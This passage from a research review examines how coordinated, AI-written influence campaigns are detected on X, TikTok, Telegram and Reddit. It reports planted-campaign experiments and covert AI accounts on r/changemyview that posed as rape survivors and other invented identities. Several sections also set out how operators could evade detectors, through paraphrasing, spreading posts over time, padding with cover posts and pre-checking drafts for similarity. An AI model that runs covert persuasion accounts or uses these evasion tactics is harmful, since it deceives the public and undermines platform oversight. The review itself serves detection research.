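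Several traces specific to TikTok, videos that reply to, extend or play alongside someone else's video, didn't work because they mostly reflected ordinary political argument. Posting times did reveal coordinated accounts, but some of these accounts were selling merchandise to both parties' supporters or asking for donations to families in Gaza. Different traces also revealed mostly different accounts, even within what seemed to be one campaign.

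Two people judged the TikTok clusters by hand because there was no list of known campaign accounts to check them against, so the true-positive rate is unknown. Matching usernames and watermarks are good evidence because the graph did not use them.

### What takedown labels leave out

Every test on Twitter's archive assumes that the platform correctly labelled the accounts it suspended. Luceri and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know how Twitter identified those accounts. If it used shared retweets or synchronised posting, a graph built from the same evidence will score well partly because it repeats Twitter's method. Campaigns that left no such traces may never have entered the archive, so a true-positive rate of 88% may only measure performance on the campaigns that were easiest to catch.

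Some labels may also be wrong. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) notes that neither its researchers nor Twitter could be certain of the origins and intentions of every account in the archive. Even correct labels apply to whole campaigns and, as Silva and colleagues note, don't record which accounts worked together. Researchers can therefore check whether a method ranks the right accounts highly, but not whether it links them correctly.

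The campaigns also predate ChatGPT's release in 2022. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (2023), the archive covers 2008 to 2021. This may be less of a problem for graphs based on retweets, links and timing, since similar text was already the weakest of the five traces that Luceri and colleagues tested. But the archive can't show how well any of these traces would work if a language model chose when each account posts and what it shares.

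The ordinary accounts used for comparison are another problem. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard set, which comes from Indiana University. It covers 26 campaigns and includes more than 13 million posts from 303,000 ordinary accounts that used the same hashtags on Twitter as the campaigns on the same dates. These accounts are a fairer comparison than random users, but most have no connection to each other, so they are easier to tell from a campaign than a fan club or a political party would be. Vargas and colleagues included organised groups, which caused some of the most memorable errors.

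The researchers also collected at most 100 tweets per ordinary account from the period of a campaign, whereas Twitter's archive contains each suspended account's full history. The Chinese data used by Luceri and colleagues has about 2,700 tweets per campaign account and 46 per ordinary one. An account with 2,700 tweets has far more chances to match another account, so part of the AUC of 0.83 may reflect the amount of data rather than coordination. Silva and colleagues allow for activity in their null model, but they also require each account to have enough posts to analyse. About half of the campaign accounts passed this filter, compared with fewer than 4% of the ordinary ones, which left roughly equal numbers of each.

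*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* used an even easier comparison in its test on 1,140 ChatGPT-driven bots. Simple graphs of shared retweets and posting times each reached an F1 of 0.99, which suggests that AI-written text did not help hide the bots. But the human accounts came from four older collections that researchers had assembled for other purposes, so those accounts had little reason to retweet the same posts as the bots or post at the same times.

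### Fewer data to check the results

Researchers can still rerun one another's methods on the old campaigns because copies of the labelled data remain in use, but testing the methods on new campaigns has become much harder. X no longer offers the archive and, as Pote and colleagues report, has made its data extremely expensive for researchers. The Indiana group collected its comparison accounts with a search tool that Twitter gave to academics, so few outsiders could now assemble an equivalent set for a campaign from 2026. As a result, most of the studies above draw on the same few dozen operations, and their methods may not suit others.

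Links in old data can also stop working. Many links in Twitter's archive had been shortened, and by 2020 some of them led only to companies that sell web addresses. Vargas and colleagues therefore compared the short links without resolving them, which would have missed the match when two accounts shared the same page through different short links.

TikTok's research service limits how much data researchers can request and sometimes returns incomplete records. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues needed a separate tool to download videos and comments. When they simulated losing 5% and 10% of their data, their methods still found nearly all the same coordinated accounts, so small gaps may not matter much.

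Losing an entire type of data is more serious. X no longer shows which app sent each tweet, so outside researchers can't use this information to look for new campaigns. Pote and colleagues used it to find 12 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency that were posting through five little-known apps. Activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours, and the accounts only retweeted real news outlets or fake local ones. Across the 26 campaigns, adding app data raised the median AUC from 0.56 to 0.64.

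## Experiments that plant AI-written campaigns in real data

A researcher who creates a fake campaign and mixes it into real posts knows exactly which accounts belong to it. Takedown archives don't provide this certainty, because platforms can label only the campaigns they caught. The researcher can also change one thing at a time, such as the wording or the timing, and see which detectors stop working. In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues proposed building artificial campaigns from pieces of real ones, because platforms' limits on data sharing had left researchers without benchmark data.

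The real posts around a planted campaign may include other campaigns that nobody has found, and the researcher would count a correct flag on one of those as a false positive.

### How TeleTwin's campaigns worked

Despoina Antonakaki and Sotiris Ioannidis planted 20 kinds of campaign in Telegram data for *TeleTwin*. On Telegram, channels broadcast to subscribers and spread one another's messages by forwarding them. The platform publishes no takedown data, so outsiders have even less to check a detector against than on X. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025, mostly in English and Russian. About a fifth were about the war in Gaza or the conflict between Iran and Israel.

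Each planted campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels, and a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote their posts. Each fake channel imitated the voice of a real one. It posted ten ordinary messages a day about that day's headlines as cover, and promoted the campaign's story, usually four times a day. The stories were fictional (in one, an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys), and nothing was posted to Telegram.

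In some campaigns the fake channels all posted the same text, and in others each posted its own paraphrase. In "cross-lingual" campaigns half of them wrote in Russian and half in English, and in "persona" campaigns each restated the story in its borrowed voice. The channels posted either within five minutes of one another or over six hours. Some campaigns included a link, some ran during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, when real channels were busiest, and some spread vague rumours with no distinctive names. In two designs, each channel pushed the story only once a day. The researchers generated every campaign three times, with different text and borrowed voices each time.

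They then ran five detectors. The first looked for channels that posted identical text within an hour, the second for channels that posted the same link within an hour, and the third for channels that posted in the same two-minute intervals more often than their activity would predict. The fourth looked for posts with similar wording within six hours, and the fifth for posts with similar meaning within six hours. The fifth compared numerical representations of the posts, which are similar for an English post and its Russian translation. It matched two posts if the cosine similarity of their representations was at least 0.85.

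Two busy news channels will have many matching posts just because they cover the same events. In early tests that used raw counts, large real channels ranked above the planted ones. The researchers therefore divided the number of matches between two channels by their volume of posts:

wᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / √(nᵢnⱼ)

Here cᵢⱼ is the number of matching pairs of posts, and nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of original posts on each channel. Two newsrooms that each post 200 messages a day and match on ten of them get a weight of 0.05. Two campaign channels that each post 14 messages and match on four get 0.29. A channel's final score is the sum of its five highest weights.

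### Results by signal

The table gives the AUC for separating campaign channels from up to 195 organic ones. Campaigns had ten channels, no link and four story posts per channel per day, except where a row lists a different setting.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, same time, with link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
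| Paraphrased, same time | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Same, but only five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Cross-lingual, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased vague rumours, spread out | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Same, one story post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
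| Persona, vague rumours, spread out, one story post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

An operator with a language model can easily defeat the first three detectors. Identical-text matching found copied campaigns perfectly, but its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 when each channel posted its own version of the message. The AUC for synchrony fell from 0.95–0.97 to 0.42–0.54 when the channels spread their posts over six hours. Shared links detected the campaign perfectly if it used one and were useless otherwise. Some AUCs fell below 0.5, presumably because real channels sometimes copy one another or post at the same moment, which made them look more suspicious than the campaign.

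Similar wording was harder to remove, partly because paraphrases of a story about an invented relief group still contain the group's name. When the campaigns paraphrased vague rumours, which have no such name, the AUC dropped to about 0.75. The persona campaigns may look slightly easier to catch by wording than they should, because in 3–6% of their story posts the model failed to produce a rewrite and the channel posted the original text instead.

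The detector that looks for similar meaning separated campaign channels from organic ones almost perfectly in all 18 designs with four story posts a day. For a campaign with N channels, at least 87% of the N highest-ranked channels belonged to it. Translation made no difference. All of these campaigns had to keep repeating a message, and the detector measures that repetition directly.

### Quiet campaigns

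The same detector was much less useful against channels that pushed a vague rumour once a day. When the channels paraphrased the rumour, on average only one of the ten highest-ranked channels belonged to the campaign, a precision of 0.10. In the persona version, precision was 0.03, with one correct channel among the 30 top-ten places across the three repetitions.

Yet the AUC was still 0.94 for the paraphrased campaign and 0.87 for the persona campaign. AUC compares campaign channels with all organic channels, most of which have little in common with any other. At an AUC of 0.94, a campaign channel outranks 94% of the organic channels on average. The other 6%, about 12 of the 195 organic channels, are enough to fill the top ten.

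The scoring formula roughly explains those 12. A quiet channel posts 11 messages a day, one of which matches a message on each of the other campaign channels. Each weight is then 1/11, and the five highest add up to a score of about 0.45. Among 100 of the real channels, the median score in the first week of July was 0.14, but a tenth scored above 0.44. The quiet campaign therefore stands out from a typical channel but not from the most repetitive tenth. A louder channel, with four matches among 14 posts, scores about 1.4.

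Lowering the threshold enough to catch 80% of the persona campaign's channels would also flag 16.6% of organic channels, which in this test means eight correct flags and about 32 wrong ones. Among 10,000 channels with the same ten-channel campaign, the same rates would give eight correct flags and about 1,660 wrong ones. The number of wrong flags would probably be even higher, because the score uses each channel's five closest matches, and each organic channel would have about 50 times as many others to resemble by accident.

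Even for the louder campaigns, where the results were good, the same 80% threshold flagged up to 0.3% of organic channels. That is less than one channel in this test but would be up to 30 in 10,000.

### Errors by political perspective

In the test with the quiet persona campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29% of channels that compile open-source intelligence and 27% of channels aligned with Iran. It wrongly flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli channels.

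A different detector and a different fortnight gave almost the opposite result for Israeli channels. During the June war, the wording detector flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%), 56% of the open-source intelligence channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. None of these rates is precise. The group most at risk depends on the detector and the news, so a platform couldn't fix the problem by adjusting for one group once.

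Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the errors to channels whose output is repetitive for ordinary reasons. Aggregators relay the same news agencies, and state-aligned outlets echo one another. Some of the state-aligned outlets may be coordinated, since earlier research found that Kremlin-related channels worked together during the war in Ukraine. In that case, the researchers would have counted correct detections of coordination as errors. This is less likely to explain the errors on independent aggregators, which would look similar even if nobody directed them.

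### A background written by one model

*TeleTwin* is also the name of a simulator that the researchers built as a second place to plant campaigns. A language model simulates 100 of the real channels, hour by hour. It is given each channel's description, eight of its old posts and a feed of recent messages, and it posts at roughly the channel's usual rate. The news comes from the real messages of another 20 channels, which are run by states or state media.

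The simulator reproduced some features of real Telegram. Its daily number of posts about the conflict correlated at 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model that posted more whenever the state channels did. On the first day of the Iran–Israel war, however, posts about the conflict only doubled in the simulation but rose more than tenfold on the real channels. A classifier could also tell simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

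When the researchers planted campaigns in this simulation, all five detectors failed. In the real data, the meaning detector had found every paraphrased campaign with four story posts a day, but in the simulation its AUC was about 0.6. At the threshold where it caught 80% of the campaign's channels, it also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 organic channels.

The main reason was that the organic channels had become too alike. With no campaign present, their median score for similar meaning was 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 for the same channels in real life. The same model wrote posts for all 100 channels in response to the same headlines, so it kept producing near-identical posts. A campaign channel with a score of 1.4 would not stand out among them.

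The simulated channels also hid the same four story posts among more ordinary messages, about 45 a day instead of ten. By the same rough calculation as before, that would lower a channel's score to about 0.40, slightly below the quiet campaigns in the real data. Those quiet campaigns still had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.87, so the extra messages probably explain some of the failure but not most of it.

The researchers see this as a warning about real platforms, where more and more ordinary users write with AI. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a factor of 40 is probably far too high as a forecast, because real people use different models, bring their own opinions and experiences, and often ask only for help with wording. The result is a stronger reason for researchers to be careful with simulations, where a detector could look useless even though it works on real posts. A simulation with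 artificially varied organic users could instead make a detector look better than it is.

### When organic channels repeat the story

In some of the simulations, the researchers had five organic channels follow each campaign channel, so its posts appeared in their feeds. Organic channels rarely forwarded these posts, but they retold the story in their own words. In the two runs of the paraphrased campaign, 15 organic channels published 46 and 31 such retellings. Most of the 15 followed a campaign channel. When no organic channel followed the campaign, none retold its story.

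Antonakaki and Ioannidis call this "narrative laundering". It causes false positives in the meaning detector because a channel that retells a story soon after reading it produces a post close to the campaign's in meaning and time. In each run, the detector wrongly flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had retold a story.

The detector flagged more than half of all organic channels, so it would have flagged about eight of the 15 even if retelling the story made no difference. The simulation therefore gives only weak evidence of how often this happens, but the problem doesn't depend on the simulation. For example, a real mother near the water plant might read one of the fake posts, remember that her son was ill last week and write about it that evening. Her post would resemble the campaign's in subject, meaning and timing.

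Evidence from outside the text could help separate her from the fake accounts. She has probably had her account for years, and she posted after the campaign did. The researchers suggest looking at account history, changes in an account's place in the network, and who influences whom.

### Adding up single-post scores

An analyst can also run a single-post detector, instead of comparing posts for similar meaning, and look for times, users or topics with unusually many high scores. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) tested this by planting GPT-generated messages in real streams of posts. The strongest single-post detector was based on RoBERTa, the small language model described earlier. Adding up the detectors' results by time, user and topic revealed clear patterns from the planted "micro-campaigns".

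This can work even with a poor detector. Suppose that a detector flags 40% of a campaign's posts and 5% of human ones, and that people publish 200 posts about the water plant in an hour. The detector will wrongly flag about ten of them, give or take three. If the campaign adds 50 posts in the same hour, the total flagged rises to about 30, far outside the normal range. The analyst still can't tell which of the 30 flagged posts are the campaign's, but has good reason to examine that hour more closely.

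If the operator spreads the 50 posts over a whole day, they are mixed with 4,800 human ones. The detector wrongly flags about 240 of the human posts, give or take 15, so the 20 campaign posts it also flags would be easy to miss. The analyst can group the posts by topic instead. If people wrote only 100 posts about school absences that day, and all of the campaign's posts were on that topic, the detector would flag about 25 posts, compared with five without the campaign. Grouping by account helps if the accounts keep posting. If an account had 20 posts, the detector would flag about eight of them if the campaign ran it and one if an ordinary person did. Trokhymovych and colleagues relied on this when they averaged scores over each account's tweets.

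Unlike similarity in meaning, this signal doesn't require the accounts to agree, so it could in principle detect a network that posts on both sides of an argument, as IntelEye's reportedly did. But it also counts against ordinary people who use AI. A non-native speaker who runs every post through a chatbot would have a high average score, and more posts would only increase the detector's confidence.

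Adding up single-post scores also works only if the scores contain some information. GPTZero flagged tweets from Dawkins and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o less often than human tweets, so adding up its flags would make such a campaign look more human than real users.

### The 2024 US election

Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Machine-written posts and signs of coordination both increased, whether the posts were grouped by user, by time or by new topic. Nobody had planted a campaign in these posts, so there is no list of members to check this result against. The main evidence for it is the method's success in finding planted campaigns and the way the flagged posts clustered.

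Growth in AI-generated content is the easier part to believe, but it could happen without any campaign. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) reports that the share of text on the blogging site Medium that a detector attributed to AI rose from 10.2% in December 2022 to 30.2% in July 2023. The paper's explanation is that ordinary writers adopted the new tools. Political posters could have done the same in 2024.

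A rise can also come from the detector's mistakes, so a baseline matters. On Reddit, the same detector flagged about 1.3% of posts between January and November 2022. That was below its false-positive rate, which is consistent with almost no AI text. A baseline is harder to establish for election posts because their subjects keep changing. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) built its own detector to study AI content on X during the 2024 election, and took its human examples from tweets about the 2020 election. Those tweets are a safe source of human writing, but they can't show how people wrote about the events of 2024.

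The evidence for coordination is weaker still. When news breaks during an election, thousands of people write about it in the same hour, often in similar words. If the detector tends to misclassify posts on a new subject, its errors will cluster by time and topic, as a campaign's posts would. The evidence would be stronger if the flagged accounts also shared a trait that the method had not used, such as similar creation dates or a habit of reposting one another.

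### Agents that develop coordination themselves

In the planted campaigns, researchers decided when each account would post and what it would promote. Orlando and colleagues let the ten campaign agents in their simulated network of 50 make more of these decisions. They ran three versions, three times each. In one, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the last, they held regular votes on strategy.

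| | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy votes | Organic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity in meaning between posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in which posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Agents in the "goal only" column didn't know who their teammates were, and teammates made up only nine of the 49 other agents, or 18%. Yet 82% of their re-shares were of teammates' posts, presumably because teammates were posting what the agents had been told to promote. An operator therefore can't remove the group's traces just by not telling agents who their teammates are.

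Later versions added little to the similarity in meaning. In one version, an agent proposed that the team "rotate focus so each member highlights a different aspect of the narrative", but the posts were still slightly more alike than when agents knew only their goal. The high starting value of 0.89 may be largely due to the design of the simulation. All ten campaign agents had the same instructions, which a more careful operator would at least vary, while the organic agents had profiles drawn from real Twitter users in two opposing political camps.

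In the simulation, more than 80% of the organic agents who already agreed with the campaign adopted its hashtag after seeing no more than ten of its posts. A coordination graph built from hashtags would have linked many of these supporters to the campaign as if they were members.

Orlando and colleagues measured these traces but didn't test whether a detector could use them to find the campaign. Such a test would have been unusually easy, because ten of the network's 50 accounts were campaign agents. That is one in five, compared with one in 2,000 in the water-plant example.

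### From planted campaigns to real operators

These experiments give stronger evidence when a detector fails than when it succeeds. If paraphrasing defeats identical-text matching in a planted campaign, a real operator can evade it the same way. But finding a planted campaign shows only that the detector works against the tactics the researchers included, and a real operator can try others.

In all of *TeleTwin*'s campaigns, every channel promoted the same claim within six hours. The water-plant accounts instead share a subject but make different claims. A mother writes about stomach aches, a plumber about his dog and a school nurse about absences, and readers draw the conclusion for themselves. Many pairs of these posts could therefore fall below the detector's threshold of 0.85. An operator could also wait a day between posts, beyond the six-hour limit, or run the same kind of meaning model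 on the posts before publishing them and rewrite any that were too similar.

Another easy tactic is to add ordinary posts as cover. By the rough formula above, a channel with four story posts a day needs about 41 ordinary ones to bring its score down to 0.44, the level that a tenth of real channels exceed. A language model can write those in minutes. The 195 real channels averaged about 30 messages a day, so a total of 45 would not look strange on Telegram. On a site where most people post once or twice a day, that volume would itself attract attention.

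The model that writes the posts matters more for some methods than for others. Qwen2.5-72B is well behind the best models of late 2026, which could probably vary their wording more and keep up more convincing personas. That should weaken the wording detector further but affect the meaning detector less, because a campaign that repeats one claim still repeats it in better prose. Added-up scores from a single-post detector are the most vulnerable to a change of model, since they depend entirely on the model's writing being recognisable. A good result for this method on GPT's messages is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a model fine-tuned to sound like the local users.

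Human-run campaigns suggest which traces are likely to remain when AI writes the posts. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examined campaigns in which paid workers posed as a grassroots movement, and found very similar patterns in all of them. It offers two explanations: workers who don't believe in the cause put little effort into inventing distinct personas or varying their behaviour, and any information campaign has to coordinate its message. A language model largely removes the first problem because it can easily generate new personas, but the operator still has to coordinate the message.

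Real operators don't always take advantage of this. ISD's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) describes how the Matryoshka operation targeted Germany's regional elections and identifies weaknesses that could help investigators detect it. Tests against a perfectly adaptive opponent would therefore underestimate how many campaigns simple methods can catch, though the careless campaigns may not be the most important ones to find.

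*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard bot benchmarks give inflated results because they choose their human accounts at random. It recommends comparing bots with innocent users who post just as often, training on older elections and testing on current ones, and moving detectors from one platform to another. *TeleTwin*'s real channels partly meet that standard because they are busy and post about the same events as the campaigns, but its campaigns were fixed in advance. A harder test would let one team revise its campaign each time another team caught it, and would count how many rounds the detectors lasted and how many organic channels they flagged.

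## Shared style and unusual persuasive skill: the r/changemyview accounts

The planted Telegram campaigns were detectable by meaning because their channels kept repeating a claim. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. These accounts had no claim to repeat because they argued against whatever each poster believed. Anyone looking for the group in its public comments would have had to rely mainly on how the accounts wrote and how often they changed people's minds.

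### How the accounts worked

Posters on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, so the site keeps a public record of successful persuasion. The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* describes how the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on forum comments that had earned deltas.

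For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model chose the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked it for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. Some replies included invented life stories. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, accounts claimed to be rape survivors, people who worked with trauma patients, and Black opponents of Black Lives Matter.

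### What Reddit caught

The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it. They contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026, *How Far Did They Go?*). Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company had not known about the experiment until after it ran.

Yet Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, which notes some confusion over the order of events. Lee said the company had detected "many of these fake accounts".

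If Reddit's own systems caught all 21 accounts before the researchers came forward, they had a true-positive rate of 62%. Their precision is unknown because Reddit has not explained which signals they used or how many ordinary accounts they caught in the same period. The other 13 accounts remained, which suggests that Reddit caught the 21 one at a time and did not recognise them as a group, which would have allowed it to look for others like them.

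### How persuasive the accounts were

The table compares each condition's average success rate with the records of individual forum users. "Active users" had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and "experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

| | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Active users with a lower rate | Experts with a lower rate |
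|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.18 | 0.13–0.25 | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12–0.23 | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Community aligned | 0.09 | 0.05–0.14 | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human comments | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | – | – |

The human rate covers direct replies to a post and counts a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion that followed. The AI accounts may have had an advantage because they replied quickly, but the researchers report that the results held after accounting for timing. Personalisation made little difference, since the gap between 0.18 and 0.17 is well within the margin of error.

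The 99th percentile ranking is for the average of all personalised comments, which came from many accounts. The researchers randomised posts, not accounts, so this figure doesn't show that any one account was that persuasive.

The published rates also exclude many comments that a platform would see. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, a success rate of 7.7%. That is still well above 3%, but a detector that counted every comment would find a smaller difference than the published rates suggest.

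### A test for improbable success

Suppose that a platform flags any account with far more deltas than luck would explain. The archive of the experiment contains 1,532 comments, or about 45 per account. An ordinary user with a 3% success rate would earn 1.35 deltas from 45 comments on average. Jaidka and Ahmed cite public totals of between six and 12 deltas per account. The chance that the ordinary user earns at least six is

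P(X ≥ 6) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(45, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97⁴⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.2%. Among 10,000 equally active people, around 22 would reach six deltas by luck.

The real number of false alarms would be much larger because some people argue better than others. Six deltas in 45 comments is a rate of 13.3%. In the Zurich data, 1.3% of active users had a rate above 16.8%, and 11.1% had a rate above 9%, so between 130 and 1,110 people in every 10,000 would have a rate above 13.3%. The test would flag all of them, including some who were lucky rather than skilled.

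How many AI accounts the test would catch depends on how persuasive they are:

| Account's underlying success rate | Chance of at least six deltas in 45 comments |
|---|---|
| 3% (average human) | 0.2% |
| 6% | 5% |
| 9% (community aligned) | 22% |
| 17% (generic) | 80% |

If all 34 accounts had a success rate of 17%, the test would catch about 27 of them. It would also flag 130 to 1,110 real people, so its precision would be between 2% and 17%. That might be good enough for choosing which accounts to review, but not for banning anyone.

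The figure of 45 comments is also only an average. If Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts early on, the other 13 probably posted most of the comments. The delta totals support this, because the accounts earned 137 deltas in total, while 34 accounts with at least six each would have earned at least 204. Split among 13 accounts, 137 deltas is about 10.5 each. If those 13 had posted all 1,783 comments, they would have averaged 137 comments each. An ordinary user with that many comments has a 23% chance of earning at least six deltas, so the least successful of the accounts would not have stood out. The chance of earning at least 12 is about 0.1%.

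### Finding the accounts without hindsight

The group's combined record is much harder to attribute to luck than any single account's. At the human rate, 1,783 comments would receive about 53 deltas, give or take seven, but these received 137. However, an analyst can do this calculation only after identifying the 34 accounts.

Little public evidence linked the accounts. The 1,532 archived comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never appeared together, and a coordination graph based on shared threads would have shown almost no links. The accounts also had no common cause to promote. The researchers always set a delay of at least ten minutes before posting, so a pooled chart of response times might have shown an unnatural lack of very fast replies, but this too would have been hard to see in a single account. Reddit's private records, such as login addresses, would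 probably have been more useful.

Hindsight also affects what analysts measure. Someone who has read the released comments knows to count deltas, citations and disagreements. With enough features, an analyst could find some that separate almost any 34 accounts from everyone else. A fair test would fix the features and thresholds using comments from before November 2024, then score every active account on the forum and count the real people it flagged. Neither the Zurich researchers nor Jaidka and Ahmed ran such a test.

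Even a test that worked would detect an account only after it had changed several people's minds. An account with a success rate of 17% needs about 35 comments to earn six deltas.

### The accounts' rhetoric

Jaidka and Ahmed looked for a more direct signature in the comments. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label the rhetorical moves in all 1,532 comments, which came from 33 of the accounts. By these labels, 74.8% of the comments cited an outside authority, such as a law or a research report, and 64.7% claimed relevant personal experience. A move that disagreed with or corrected the poster appeared in 93.3%, and a move towards agreement appeared in 72.6%.

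Jaidka and Ahmed compared the covert accounts with earlier studies of human comments on the forum. In those studies, most counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. They conclude that the differences appear to be the "discursive signature" of the covert accounts. But the human comments came from different threads, and a comparison within the same threads has not yet been done.

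That gap matters most for disagreement. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the poster's view, while replies further down a thread may agree. The AI accounts posted about one comment per thread, presumably almost always as a direct reply, so the rules would produce a figure near 93%. If the human baseline included replies further down, the difference may have little to do with AI.

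The use of outside authority is a more promising signal, though it has the same weakness as the delta count. If a typical person cites a source in 40% of comments (an invented figure), they would do so in about 18 of 45 comments, give or take three. An AI account at the measured rate would do so in about 34. That gap would make a human author very unlikely if everyone cited sources at similar rates, but some people habitually cite them in nearly every comment. The test requires data on how much individuals differ, and the earlier studies report only averages.

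Half of the comments in the archive were between 200 and 256 words long. That is a narrow range for 33 accounts that were supposed to belong to unrelated people, although there is no figure for human comments in the same threads to compare it with. Comments of that length also give a single-post detector far more text than a tweet does.

The other feature is the invented identities, which the accounts claimed in 42.9% of comments, or about 20 times per account. A real user's age, job and family history have to fit together, so an investigator could look for an account that claimed to be a teenager in one thread and a retired nurse in another. Jaidka and Ahmed did not check for such contradictions. This approach would wrongly flag fewer honest people than counting citations, but an operator could defeat it by giving the model a fixed biography and a record of its earlier comments.

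### Do models argue alike?

A shared style could in principle expose a group even if none of its members is unusually persuasive. Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues tested this in *AI Argues Differently* (2025), using 13,498 older posts from the same forum. They had GPT-3.5-turbo and two small open models reply to each post, then compared those replies with the post's most and least upvoted human comments. On measures of argument quality, such as how well a reply justified its claims, the correlation between two models' replies to the same post averaged 0.51, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 between a model's reply and a human's. The models' replies were more positive and more explicitly respectful than the human comments, and they referred less often to other people in the discussion.

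A simple classifier using these features was 99% accurate, but all the AI replies came from old models and a single prompt. On an outside benchmark with 27 models, a version retrained on the benchmark's data was 88% accurate on texts from r/changemyview. The AI texts there were continuations of the first 30 words of human comments, which probably made their style more human.

*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) studied the same three models and found that nearly every reply expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with the title phrase. Human comments that earned deltas seldom did this. Yet in 83% of comparisons, crowdworkers judged the AI reply more likely to change the poster's mind. A formula therefore won't necessarily put readers off, and an operator can easily tell a model to avoid that opening.

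A feature that suggests AI writing in one study may suggest human writing in another. Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues found that models used fewer distinct words relative to length than people did. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, found that AI texts repeated words less than human ones. The likely reason is length, since longer texts repeat more words. The models in the first study could write up to 600 tokens, while the AI texts in the second were close in length to the human ones. An analyst who applied a vocabulary rule from one study to the other's texts would flag human texts as AI-written.

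Modzelewski and colleagues mainly studied whether language models can recognise persuasion, rather than who wrote a text. They built Persuaficial, a benchmark of about 65,000 AI-written persuasive texts in six languages. They found that a single instruction to the writing model can hide much of the rhetoric that a detector would look for. The detecting models' F1 fell by about 20% on average when the writing model was told to make the persuasion subtler, and rose by about 5% when it was told to intensify it.

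The four detecting models did poorly on texts from r/changemyview even before the texts were disguised. Their F1 scores on human-written texts were 0.62 to 0.67, while labelling every text persuasive would have scored 0.67. A platform therefore can't assume that a general-purpose model will detect skilled argument on the forum from the text alone.

An operator's accounts may be no more uniform than others. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined a social network for AI agents on which four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments. The study attributes all four to one operator, partly because they worked through posts in order, commenting in rapid succession. But each account's comments were more varied in meaning than usual, with an average similarity of 0.157 against a baseline of 0.258. A test for homogeneity would have ranked these accounts as less suspicious than the others. They stood out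 because they commented so often and so soon after one another.

### Combining style with other signals

One response is to combine several weak measures. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, scored six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities with the formula

SNC = ¼ (H + B + R − D)

H is the average similarity in meaning between a source's posts, B is how much it posts in bursts, R is how many of its common three-word phrases also appear in other sources, and D is the variety of its vocabulary. The method rescales each measure from 0 to 1 within each news event, so some source will always rank first, even if none are coordinating.

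The Reddit community r/CredibleDefense scored 0.51 to 0.62 for similarity in meaning, compared with 0.32 to 0.46 for the Telegram channels during the two main events. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the community's higher scores to its members' shared military vocabulary rather than coordination.

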